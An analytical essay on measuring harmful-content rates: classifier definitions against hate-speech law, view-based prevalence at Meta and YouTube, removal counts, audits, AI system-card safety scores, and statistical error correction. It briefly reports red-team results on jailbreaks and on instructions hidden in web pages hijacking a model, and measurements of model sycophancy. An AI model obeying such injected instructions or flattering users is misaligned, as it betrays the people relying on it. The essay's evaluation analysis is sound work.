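All four labels are broader than the offence in some respects. Microsoft's example of severity level 4 is a sentence calling everyone in an identity group ugly, which is insulting but falls well short of inciting violence. OpenAI's hate category includes hatred that someone merely expresses, even in a private conversation with a chatbot. Perspective's definition would cover a reader's comment calling a newspaper column idiotic garbage.

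The same labels can also be too narrow. OpenAI's two hate categories accept only text, so a racist cartoon can't trigger them, although cartoons can also incite hatred. Neither OpenAI's definition nor either of Llama Guard's mentions genocide denial. A classifier may flag denial anyway, because deniers often write hatefully, but it has little to detect in an essay that disputes the number of victims in a calm, scholarly tone. A politely worded appeal to drive a religious minority out of town may also fall outside Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion.

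Some classifier categories cover part of an offence along with a lot of unrelated material. In Llama Guard's taxonomy, a call to murder members of an ethnic group fits both the hate category and "violent crimes", which covers genocide and hate-motivated violence. A firm that counts only the hate category may miss some of the worst incitement, but if it adds violent crimes, it also counts content about kidnapping and cruelty to animals.

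Azure's severity scale has a similar problem. Microsoft intends the levels to reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, not whether the content is legal. Level 2 includes praise or protection of an identity group, level 3 prejudice and stereotypes, level 4 slurs and insults, and level 5 dehumanization, bullying and "denial of events". Customers can choose a shorter scale that merges level 2 with level 3 and level 4 with level 5, so praise for a group gets the same rating as prejudice against it, and an insult gets the same rating as genocide denial. No threshold on the shorter scale can separate the insult from the denial, even in a country where only the denial is a crime.

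### A perfect classifier with the wrong definition

Suppose a platform carries 100,000 comments a month. Of these, 400 fit the vendor's definition of hate and 100 are criminal incitement, including 60 that also fit the vendor's definition. If the classifier applies that definition without error, the platform reports a harm rate of 0.4 percent, four times the true rate of criminal incitement.

In the vendor's tests, this classifier has 100 percent precision and recall. Measured against the law, its recall is 60 percent. Its precision is 15 percent, because only 60 of the 400 comments it flagged are criminal.

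The reported rate can move in the opposite direction to the amount of crime. If a football tournament brings 300 more crude but lawful comments about other nationalities, and the total number of comments stays the same, the rate rises to 0.7 percent while the amount of crime is unchanged. If the next month the tournament is over and an extremist group posts 100 criminal appeals in coded language that the vendor's definition does not cover, the rate falls back to 0.4 percent while the amount of crime doubles.

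### What the text leaves out

A better definition would solve only part of this problem, because a classifier that receives only a sentence cannot determine how it is being used. A speaker at a rally may say "They should all be driven out" as a call to action. A historian may quote the same sentence, a novelist may give it to a villain, or a tenant may post it to show what a neighbour shouted.

The other elements of the offence also depend on circumstances. Whether the speech is public depends on whether it appeared on an open page or in a chat between four relatives. Whether it could disturb the public peace in Germany depends on the audience and the timing, and a post that nobody would notice in a quiet week may be dangerous on the night after a stabbing. The platform knows some of these facts, such as the size of the group, the earlier messages and roughly where the user is, but the classifier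 can use them only if someone includes them in its input. With chatbot output, it is also unclear whose intent matters. It could be the intent of the user who asked for the text, the company that runs the bot or a person who later posts the result.

Reference labels for illegality are also less certain than most other labels, because only a court can settle whether a post was criminal, and few posts reach one. When a panel of lawyers labels a post illegal, it is predicting what a court would decide.

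### Illegal content under another heading

Platforms avoid many of these difficulties by enforcing their own terms of service instead of the law. A company can ban praise of terrorists everywhere with one sentence in its terms, so its moderators don't have to work out whether a post is a crime in Austria but not in Ireland. This is sensible for moderation, but it makes the published figures hard to use as evidence about illegal content.

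*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large social media platforms' first harmonised reports under the Digital Services Act, which cover the second half of 2025, with about 630 million entries the same platforms sent to the DSA Transparency Database. Platforms must give the ground for each action, which can be that the content was illegal or that it broke their terms.

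Most of the platforms recorded no own-initiative actions that they explicitly based on illegality. Facebook and Instagram were the main exceptions. LinkedIn and Pinterest explained that when content breaks both the law and their policies, they record it as a policy violation. Snapchat and TikTok stated that they base all own-initiative actions on their terms, although TikTok sent the database more than a hundred entries for illegal content it had acted on by itself. X wrote that it takes no measures on its own initiative "on the basis of illegality".

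Facebook and X differ on these grounds mostly because they file their decisions under different headings. To a reader who took the grounds literally, Facebook would seem to have an illegal content problem, and X would seem to have found illegal content only when someone complained. Ranking companies by the number of removals on grounds of illegality would penalise those that use that heading.

Snapchat's entries show that a single heading can cover both illegal content and content that only breaks a platform's terms. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Snapchat systematically used the database's optional field for recording that content which broke its terms was also illegal. It marked 28.9 percent of its actions against terms violations this way. This share can't be applied to other platforms, because their users and terms differ. It may not hold for all of Snapchat's actions either,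 because the database includes about 690,000 own-initiative actions under the company's terms, while its transparency report counts 19.79 million. Applying the share to these totals gives about 200,000 and 5.7 million illegal items, respectively.

Actions that follow notices of illegal content are an unreliable measure of illegality, although the person who sends the notice alleges a breach of the law. Snapchat's database entries show 1,755,538 such actions, almost 600 times the 2,961 in its report. Even a consistent count would depend on how many users complain and whether they understand the law.

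A rate of policy breaches therefore measures a different construct, and the company controls its definition. If a platform starts to allow a type of insult, its breach rate falls immediately, even if users keep posting the same things. The error indicators in the harmonised reports probably have the same limitation. When a company bases all its own-initiative removals on its terms, the natural test of a correct removal is whether the content broke those terms, so a regulator would learn little from 98 percent precision about how much of the removed content was illegal.

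### How far classifiers agree

Meta left competing classifiers out of its published test results for Llama Guard 4 because they typically follow different policies and so can't be compared directly. But buyers and regulators do compare harm rates from different classifiers, so it matters how often two classifiers label an item the same way.

The plain percentage of matching verdicts makes agreement look better than it is. Suppose two classifiers each flag 100 of 1,000 replies. Both flag the same 50, and each flags another 50 that the other passes. They agree on 900 replies, or 90 percent. But if they had flagged 10 percent of replies at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time, mostly because both would pass the bulk of the replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that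 was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Although the classifiers agree on 90 percent of all replies, they disagree about 100 of the 150 that at least one of them flagged.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using chatbots that consult documents before answering. They put 346 harmful questions to five models, with and without documents from Wikipedia, and had three classifiers judge the answers: an earlier version of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2. Kappa between Llama Guard and WildGuard was 0.66, while the two pairs that included ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. The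 share of answers flagged differed greatly by topic.

| Topic | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The taxonomies explain part of this. The ShieldGemma policies in the test covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none clearly covers a tax scam. Messick calls this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. The overall rate hides the gap because ShieldGemma's low counts for fraud and hacking offset its high counts for weapons, which puts its overall rate between those of the other two classifiers.

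Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that the three classifiers showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers, even though their absolute rates differed. The models gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the dangerous information, and far less often when the documents were irrelevant. So a classifier may be good enough to show that a change made a chatbot more dangerous, even if nobody should take its rate as the true level of harm.

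That conclusion has limits. Every model got the same questions under every condition, so the mix of topics stayed fixed, but a real platform can't control what its users ask. If users switched from asking about chemical weapons to asking about fraud, and the models behaved as they did in this test, ShieldGemma's rate would fall from 33 percent to almost zero, while Llama Guard's would fall by one percentage point. The classifiers can also rank two models in opposite orders, as the two graders did in the experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cited.

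### Giving the classifier a written policy

Some vendors respond to these objections with language models that classify content using the customer's own definitions. Llama Guard partly works this way, because Meta lets developers replace the category descriptions in the prompt. OpenAI's moderation check instead applies OpenAI's own content policy.

This fixes the most obvious mismatches. To estimate the rate of the EU offence, a firm could delete gender and disability from the hate category and add genocide denial. It could write a separate policy for each country, and when Germany amends section 130, it could change the text the same day without training a new model. The firm would also have a written definition that lawyers can read and criticise. Wallach and colleagues found that machine learning researchers often skip this level of definition. A regulator could even publish one policy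 text for every company to use.

But different models can apply the same text differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six language models received the same written instructions and answered yes-or-no questions about responses from GPT-4o-mini, such as whether each response refused the request, contained warnings or was safe. The requests either involved violence and other overt harms or sought decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

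They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two judges. When the judges rated whether an answer was safe, alpha for the overt harms ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across six languages. For the decisions and advice, it was slightly below zero in every language, so the judges agreed no more than they would by chance.

An alpha near zero can be misleading when almost every item gets the same label. In English, the judges agreed 99.8 percent of the time on whether the advice answers were refusals, but alpha was only 0.40 because there were hardly any refusals. The safety result is harder to explain this way. Raw agreement in English was 74 percent, so a pair of judges gave opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time.

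Much of this disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what is safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while most of the other judges accepted them. Haiku's position is reasonable, and Llama Guard's taxonomy has a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice that follows the same rule. The instructions did not specify whether such advice was unsafe, so each model applied its own rule. The six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but a more capable model would still have to choose a rule.

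The study therefore shows what happens when a policy is vague, and a detailed one should do better. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *HarmMetric Eval*. They collected the instructions researchers give to language-model judges and found quite different definitions of harm. Under one set, the judge checks whether a reply promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions. Under another, a reply is unsafe only if it addresses the harmful request with specific details, so a reply that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing useful is safe.

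Yang and colleagues tested nearly 20 judges and scoring methods on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and replies. The judges tended to overrate the harm in empty promises to help, even when instructed to treat such replies as harmless. A judging prompt with more detailed criteria did better than the others, and training on 300 examples improved the results further. A written policy can therefore help a good deal, but a firm has to check whether the model follows it.

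Even a model that followed its policy perfectly could not apply a rule that depends on facts it does not have. The Llama Guard model card warns that defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require up-to-date factual knowledge. For incitement, a firm could remove some of the uncertainty by adding the country, the audience size and the earlier messages to the prompt. The firm would still have to decide what "capable of disturbing the public peace" means, and copying the statute into the prompt leaves that decision to the model. A useful policy would need to summarise how courts have applied the phrase, and the firm would have to choose its own interpretation where the courts have not settled a question.

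### People disagree too

Firms usually check classifiers against human labels, but people disagree about harm. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters judged whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and how harmful it was to them and to others. They also left 5,372 comments, many of which gave reasons that did not fit the set categories.

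Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, sometimes about images they did not rate as harmful. One person found a picture with red paint "scary without knowing it is paint", since most people would assume it was blood. Others objected to distorted faces or to images that did not match the request. On average, raters thought images would harm others more than themselves, by a margin that varied between demographic groups. Wang and colleagues also found that the guidelines influenced which images people flagged and how they justified it. A company that changes its raters or guidelines can therefore get different reference labels for the same images.

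This evidence is less relevant to legal categories than to harm in general. The raters were members of the public giving their own reactions, and a third of them left no comments. Lawyers applying a statute work from precedents and are not supposed to decide by how much an image upsets them. They would probably agree with each other more often, though the study includes no figure for that.

People and models agree much better when the question is narrow. In RAG-Safety-Bench, human annotators and a language model reached a kappa of at least 0.90 on whether an answer matched a reference answer. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the six judges reached an alpha of about 0.9 on whether a model had refused a request involving overt harm, far higher than on whether its answer was safe. A firm estimating illegal incitement could therefore split the offence into smaller questions. A classifier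 could answer whether a post refers to a group, whether religion or origin defines that group, and whether the post calls for action against it. Lawyers could then judge intent and context in a sample of the remaining posts and a sample of those the classifier ruled out.

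## Which content is sampled and counted

Once a firm has defined harmful content, it has to choose the population its harm rate covers, such as the posts that people in France saw in March, and the unit it counts, such as a post, a view, a user or a conversation. Changing either one can change the rate a hundredfold, even when the content stays the same.

For example, a small platform might carry 1,000 posts in a month, 10 of which break its rules, and get 1,000,000 views in total. If each of the ten gets 20 views, they make up 1 percent of posts but only 0.02 percent of views. The next month, the totals are the same, but one of the ten violating posts gets 49,820 views while the other nine get 20 each. The rate per post is still 1 percent, but the rate per view is now 5 percent, 250 times as high as the month before.

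The EU's exposure measure corresponds to the rate per view, while the incidence figure in the UK's Schedule 8 depends on the number of illegal posts, regardless of how many people see them.

### Why platforms count views

The largest platforms prefer to sample by views. Facebook (2019) argued that content causes harm by being seen, and compared its measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Under its method, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* makes a similar case with two videos that break the rules. One stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views, while the other gets thousands of views in the few hours before YouTube removes it. A measure of how fast YouTube removes videos would rate the second case as better, even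 though that video probably did more damage.

The argument is weaker where the harm doesn't depend on the size of the audience. A death threat that only its target reads adds one view to the total, and so does a crude joke that a stranger scrolls past. Views also count the same whoever is watching, so a video promoting extreme dieting affects the rate equally whether its viewers are doctors or thirteen-year-old girls.

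### Sampled views and human labels

Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that went to content violating its rules. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the method. Meta samples views, either at random or from separate groups of content. At least two reviewers label each sampled item under Meta's rules, and a third person breaks any tie. For the last quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that hate speech received 0.02 to 0.03 percent of views on Facebook.

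For rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta published only an upper limit, "at most 0.05%", which can't show whether the true rate fell from 0.04 to 0.01 percent. The sample also left out some languages and some parts of the two services, although it covered parts that accounted for more than 90 percent of views. If hate speech made up 0.03 percent of views in the covered parts and 0.3 percent in a remaining tenth, the overall rate would be 0.057 percent, almost double the published rate.

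YouTube's violative view rate is a similar estimate for videos, but a classifier helps to choose the sample. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the procedure in an assessment that Google, YouTube's owner, commissioned and paid for. The classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1. YouTube divides views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one, and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Trained reviewers judge every sampled video, and YouTube combines the results:

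estimated rate = (share of all views in group 1 × violation rate in its sample) + the same for each other group

Weighting each group by its share of views corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose there are two groups. Low-score videos get 90 percent of all views, and 0.1 percent of those views are violating. High-score videos get the other 10 percent, of which 1.1 percent are violating. If reviewers judge 2,000 views from each group, they should find about 2 violations in the first and 22 in the second. Dividing 24 by 4,000 gives 0.6 percent. Weighting the groups gives (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 1.1), or 0.2 percent, which is the true rate.

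This use of a classifier is much safer than counting its flags, as in the million-reply example, where the classifier's mistakes directly affected the reported rate. If YouTube's classifier deteriorated, more violating videos would end up in the low-score group, but reviewers would still find them there at their true frequency. The estimate would stay right on average, with a wider margin of error.

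The method needs large samples because violations are rare. Barnett modelled a day on which reviewers judge 4,000 views and the true rate is 0.2 percent. The standard deviation of the estimate was 0.054 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin was about 0.11 points either way, more than half the true rate. Averaging 91 such days shrinks the margin to about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube published with its rate of 0.18 percent for early 2021.

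That margin covers only sampling error. YouTube states that its confidence intervals do not account for the quality of reviewers' decisions. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless video in 2,000 as harmful, they would add about 0.05 percentage points to the rate, five times the published margin. Barnett thought such errors were unlikely to be common because reviewers can consult colleagues and language experts, and YouTube waits 14 days after the quarter ends to correct mistakes. But he did not evaluate the reviewers' work or the classifier, and he had no access to the underlying data. His conclusion that the method is "statistically sound" is convincing for the sampling, but it is little evidence that the labels are accurate.

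The rate also excludes spam, as well as livestreams that don't later become ordinary videos. It depends on YouTube's current rules. YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025 and recorded a slight increase in the rate as a result.

When YouTube launched the measure, it reported that the rate had fallen from between 0.63 and 0.72 percent in late 2017 to between 0.16 and 0.18 percent in late 2020. As the NZ Herald noted, the company did not disclose the total number of views that violating videos received. That total can rise even when the rate falls. For example, if the rate drops by 70 percent while all viewing quadruples, views of violating videos rise by 20 percent.

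### Removal counts and the proactive rate

Other well-known figures come from records of day-to-day moderation, in which classifiers and human reviewers both make decisions. The simplest is the number of items a company removed or otherwise acted on, but even this depends on counting rules. When Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post. It counts the same removal on Instagram as one. Neither count includes spam posts or fake accounts that Meta blocks before they appear.

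Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the proactive rate as the number of items Meta found and acted on before users reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Facebook (2021) reports that this rate rose from 23.6 percent to more than 97 percent for hate speech on Facebook. The calculation leaves out everything that Facebook missed, so it does not show what share of all hate speech Facebook catches.

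The proactive rate can be much higher than the share of hate speech that a platform removes. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public included an internal estimate that Facebook acted on only three to five percent of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed the criticism and pointed to its prevalence figures, but a platform can remove a small share of hate speech and still have a high proactive rate and low prevalence. If users post 100,000 hateful items and Facebook removes 4,000, of which its systems found 3,880 before anyone complained, the proactive rate is 97 percent and the share removed is 4 percent. Prevalence could also be low if few people saw the other 96,000.

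The proactive rate can also change for reasons unrelated to how well Meta detects violations. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If its systems find the link before any user reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, though the technology hasn't changed. The rate also depends on how Meta counts user reports. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported in 2023, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation.

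### Why removals rise

A removal count combines three quantities:

removals = violating items × recall ÷ precision

A platform that removes 8,000 posts one month and 12,000 the next may therefore have had any of the following changes.

| | Violating posts | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Total removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| More harm | 15,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
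| Better detection | 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Over-removal | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Users are worse off if harm or over-removal has increased. Better detection reduces the number of violating posts left on the platform from 4,000 to 1,000, though it also removes more harmless ones. The platform removes 12,000 posts in all three cases, and it could describe any of them as tougher enforcement in a press release.

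To tell over-removal, more harm and better detection apart, the platform needs two human-labelled samples. A sample of removed posts provides an estimate of precision, which falls from 75 to 50 percent under over-removal but stays at 75 percent in the other two cases. A sample of everything people viewed helps separate more harm from better detection, because users see more violating content when harm rises and less when detection improves.

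A fall in removals is just as ambiguous. Facebook's actions against hate speech dropped from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in the third quarter of 2022. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributes the drop to more accurate AI, which had become better at recognising jokes between friends. If better accuracy was the only change, at least 2.9 million of the previous quarter's actions, or 21 percent, were mistakes. A reader who saw only the totals might have concluded that hate speech was declining or that Facebook had stopped looking for it.

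In January 2025, Meta deliberately reduced some enforcement, keeping its proactive systems focused on illegal and severe violations and relying more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that this halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08 percent, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in violations in March. The increase is small and the ranges touch, so it is weak evidence that the new approach exposed users to more bullying.

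Meta now also estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it acted on, as Meta's *Precision* describes. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. The same statement put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content. The Facebook precision figure allows for up to one mistake in every ten removals. The 0.1 percent figure makes mistakes seem negligible because its denominator is hundreds of billions of posts. With 100 billion posts, 0.1 percent would be 100 million wrongful removals.

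Appeals are a poor substitute for a precision sample, and Meta warns against reading them as a sign of accuracy. In one quarter in late 2021, users appealed 21,600 spam decisions on Facebook, but Meta restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had treated as spam, nearly all of them without an appeal.

| Measure | What it describes | Who decides what is violating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prevalence | Share of views | Reviewers, for a sample |
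| YouTube's violative view rate | Share of video views, excluding spam | Reviewers, for a sample that a classifier helps to choose |
| Meta's precision | Share of enforcement actions that were correct | People labelling a sample of those actions |
| Content actioned | Number of items the company acted on | Classifiers and reviewers in daily moderation |
| Proactive rate | Share of those items found before a user report | Classifiers and reviewers in daily moderation |

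### Two outside reviews of Facebook's figures

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess whether its public metrics were accurate and meaningful. Yale professors Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler chaired the group, and Facebook paid its members, which Princeton SPIA (2019) describes as standard for such boards. Plumb (2019), then Facebook's head of product policy research, summarised the findings in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way authorities measure crime. It also considered Facebook's checks on its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described".

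The group could not determine whether Facebook had carried them out as described. Its members saw confidential documents and questioned the engineers, but had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics, according to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019).

One of the group's 15 recommendations was to publish a rate per post alongside the rate per view. Facebook considered deriving it from the existing sample with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which corrects for the fact that popular posts are more likely to be drawn. The estimator counts each sampled violating post as

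total views ÷ (views in the sample × views of that post)

posts. The small platform in its viral month shows the difficulty. From a sample of 1,000 views out of 1,000,000, a post with 20 views counts as 50 posts, while each draw of the viral post counts as 0.02. The sample will probably contain the viral post about 50 times and none of the nine obscure ones, which gives an estimate of one violating post. If it happens to include an obscure post, the estimate jumps to about 51. The average over many samples is the correct answer, ten, but a single sample is almost useless. Posts that nobody viewed can never appear in it at all.

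Facebook concluded that a rate per post would require a separate labelling effort and did not make it a priority. That is a fair technical defence of counting views, but it means a regulator can't learn from a prevalence figure how much illegal material is on the service. Without a per-post rate, Facebook also lacked a good denominator for another of the group's proposals, to report removals as a share of all violating content. That share would have been close to recall, which is what people often take the proactive rate to be.

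The accounting firm EY carried out the other review and in May 2022 gave a favourable opinion on Meta's internal controls and its calculation of the figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or its labelling of violating content. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. An auditor can therefore confirm that Meta calculated the 0.02 to 0.03 percent correctly from its labels, but Meta remains responsible for the labels themselves.

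### AI safety scores on hard conversations

AI companies publish their figures in system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score called "not_unsafe", the share of test answers in which a language-model grader found no breach of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI created harder test conversations because recent models had scored almost perfectly on the old ones. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its answers.

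The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI built them around situations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without system-level safeguards, the extra protections around the model in the finished product. The score therefore measures how the model alone handles hard cases, much as China's qualified rate does.

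Testing models on cases that earlier models failed makes the comparison unfair to the earlier models. Two equally safe models might each fail on 1 percent of prompts, though not the same ones. If both are tested only on the prompts that the first model failed, the first will score 0 and the second about 99 percent, so the second will look much safer. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It expected older models to do worse because it had designed the attacks to defeat them. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which helps to show that Astra did not simply learn the attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI also cautions that scores from separate system cards are generally not comparable, since the graders and policies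 change.

The grader's mistakes also affect the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A developer has more reason to investigate a score that looks bad than to look for grader errors that make a score look good.

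### The same model on ordinary traffic

The GPT-5.5 card also estimates how often the model fails in more typical conversations. OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056 percent of turns would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. On the hard conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, a failure rate of 17.8 percent. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 300 for the same model under the same company's policies, it seems mostly because they describe different populations of conversations.

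The smaller figure is more relevant to a regulator interested in what users experience, but it is less certain. The earlier turns came from people talking to GPT-5.4, and users might have written something different to GPT-5.5. OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies, and the results differed from the real ones, sometimes by a lot. Unlike Meta's prevalence, the estimate depends on automatic labels, and at such a low rate false positives could account for much of it. OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower because the finished product has further safeguards.

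A hard test can still be useful for tracking change. The GPT-5 card includes results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In an offline test on a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o, a drop of 64 percent. In preliminary tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The offline test predicted the size of the improvement quite well, although OpenAI had trained the model against a sycophancy score.

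OpenAI found it harder to measure conversations that involve mental or emotional distress, partly because they appeared to be rare. Measured rates also depend heavily on the unit counted. If 1,000 people each have 10 conversations with a chatbot in a month, with 10 replies in each, the chatbot writes 100,000 replies. Fifty dangerous replies, each to a different person, would be 0.05 percent of replies, 0.5 percent of conversations and 5 percent of users. A company that wants to reassure the public can quote the rate per reply, which is a hundredth of the rate per user that a critic might quote.

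OpenAI's tests of long simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm use the smallest of these units, the single message, and report the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If 99 percent comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 model messages has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one violation (1 − 0.99²⁰). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance, but the published score doesn't show by how much.

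Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI uses a larger unit. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents could hijack the model. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for the previous model. The figures per attempt would be much smaller. The larger unit suits this threat better because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

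### Pass, fail and severity

These problems extend well beyond OpenAI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that 166 (79 percent) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Many researchers described the failure rate as a probability of unsafe behaviour, although it applies only to the prompts in the test.

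Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often people make the kind of request it tests. Two chatbots might each fail on 10 percent of requests for help with harassment. If such requests make up 1 in 10,000 conversations on a homework service and 1 in 100 on an anonymous chat service, the expected rates of harmful help are 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent of conversations, a hundredfold difference despite identical benchmark scores.

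Engineers usually define risk as a combination of frequency and severity. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The other 174 treated every failure alike, as Meta's prevalence measure does within each category.

Halving the failure rate need not halve the harm. Suppose a chatbot fails a test 100 times, with 90 insults and 10 sets of workable instructions for suicide. If the developer eliminates 50 of the insults, the failure rate falls by half, but all the suicide instructions remain. If the developer eliminates the instructions, the failure rate falls by only 10 percent. If each set of instructions is 100 times as harmful as an insult, the first change reduces total harm by about 5 percent and the second by about 92 percent.

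The main difficulty with weighting by severity is that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. In 2019, Facebook's advisory group recommended accounting for the seriousness of violations, and Facebook replied that this was as complex as grading the seriousness of crimes. A single weighted score would also hide a contestable moral judgment in a number that looks technical. Publishing a separate rate for each level of severity avoids the need for weights, but someone still has to define the levels, and the most severe failures may be so rare that even a large sample contains none.

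## How classification errors distort the reported rate

A firm that has settled on a definition, a population and a unit still has to account for its classifier's mistakes. In the million-reply example, these mistakes led the classifier to flag 6,590 replies when there were only 2,000 breaches. The size of the distortion depends on the classifier's recall, its specificity and the prevalence of harm.

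### The error formula

Some flags are correct. As a share of all items, they equal recall times prevalence. Other flags fall on harmless items, and their share is the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, times the share of items that are harmless. Adding the two gives the reported rate:

reported rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The classifier correctly flags 0.8 × 0.2 percent, or 0.16 percent, of the chatbot's replies. It falsely flags 0.5 percent × 99.8 percent, or 0.499 percent. In total, it flags 0.659 percent of replies.

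If the company's engineers halve how often the chatbot breaks the law, bringing the true rate to 0.1 percent, the correct flags fall to 0.08 percent of replies but the false flags stay at about 0.5 percent. The reported rate therefore falls by only 12 percent, from 0.659 to 0.580 percent of replies.

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.58% |
| 0.2% | 0.66% |
| 0.4% | 0.82% |
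| 2.44% | 2.44% |
| 10% | 8.45% |
| 20% | 16.4% |

This classifier would report a rate of 0.5 percent for a chatbot that never broke the law. At a true rate of 2.44 percent, its misses and false flags cancel out. It overstates rates below that level, which can include those for ordinary traffic, and understates rates above it, which can include those for a model under attack.

Classification errors distort changes in percentage points less than they distort ratios. With these error rates, each percentage point of true harm adds 0.795 points to the reported rate, so the halving lowers the reported rate by 0.08 points when the true rate fell by 0.1. A regulator who follows one service over time can learn something from such differences, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same.

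### Undoing the errors

A firm that knows its classifier's recall and specificity can solve the formula for prevalence:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the chatbot example, it gives (0.00659 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1), which is 0.00159 / 0.795, or 0.2 percent. The correction recovers the true rate exactly because the error rates in the example are exact, but real firms have only estimates of theirs.

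| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 99.6% | 0.33% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.20% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 99.3% | −0.05% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.18% |

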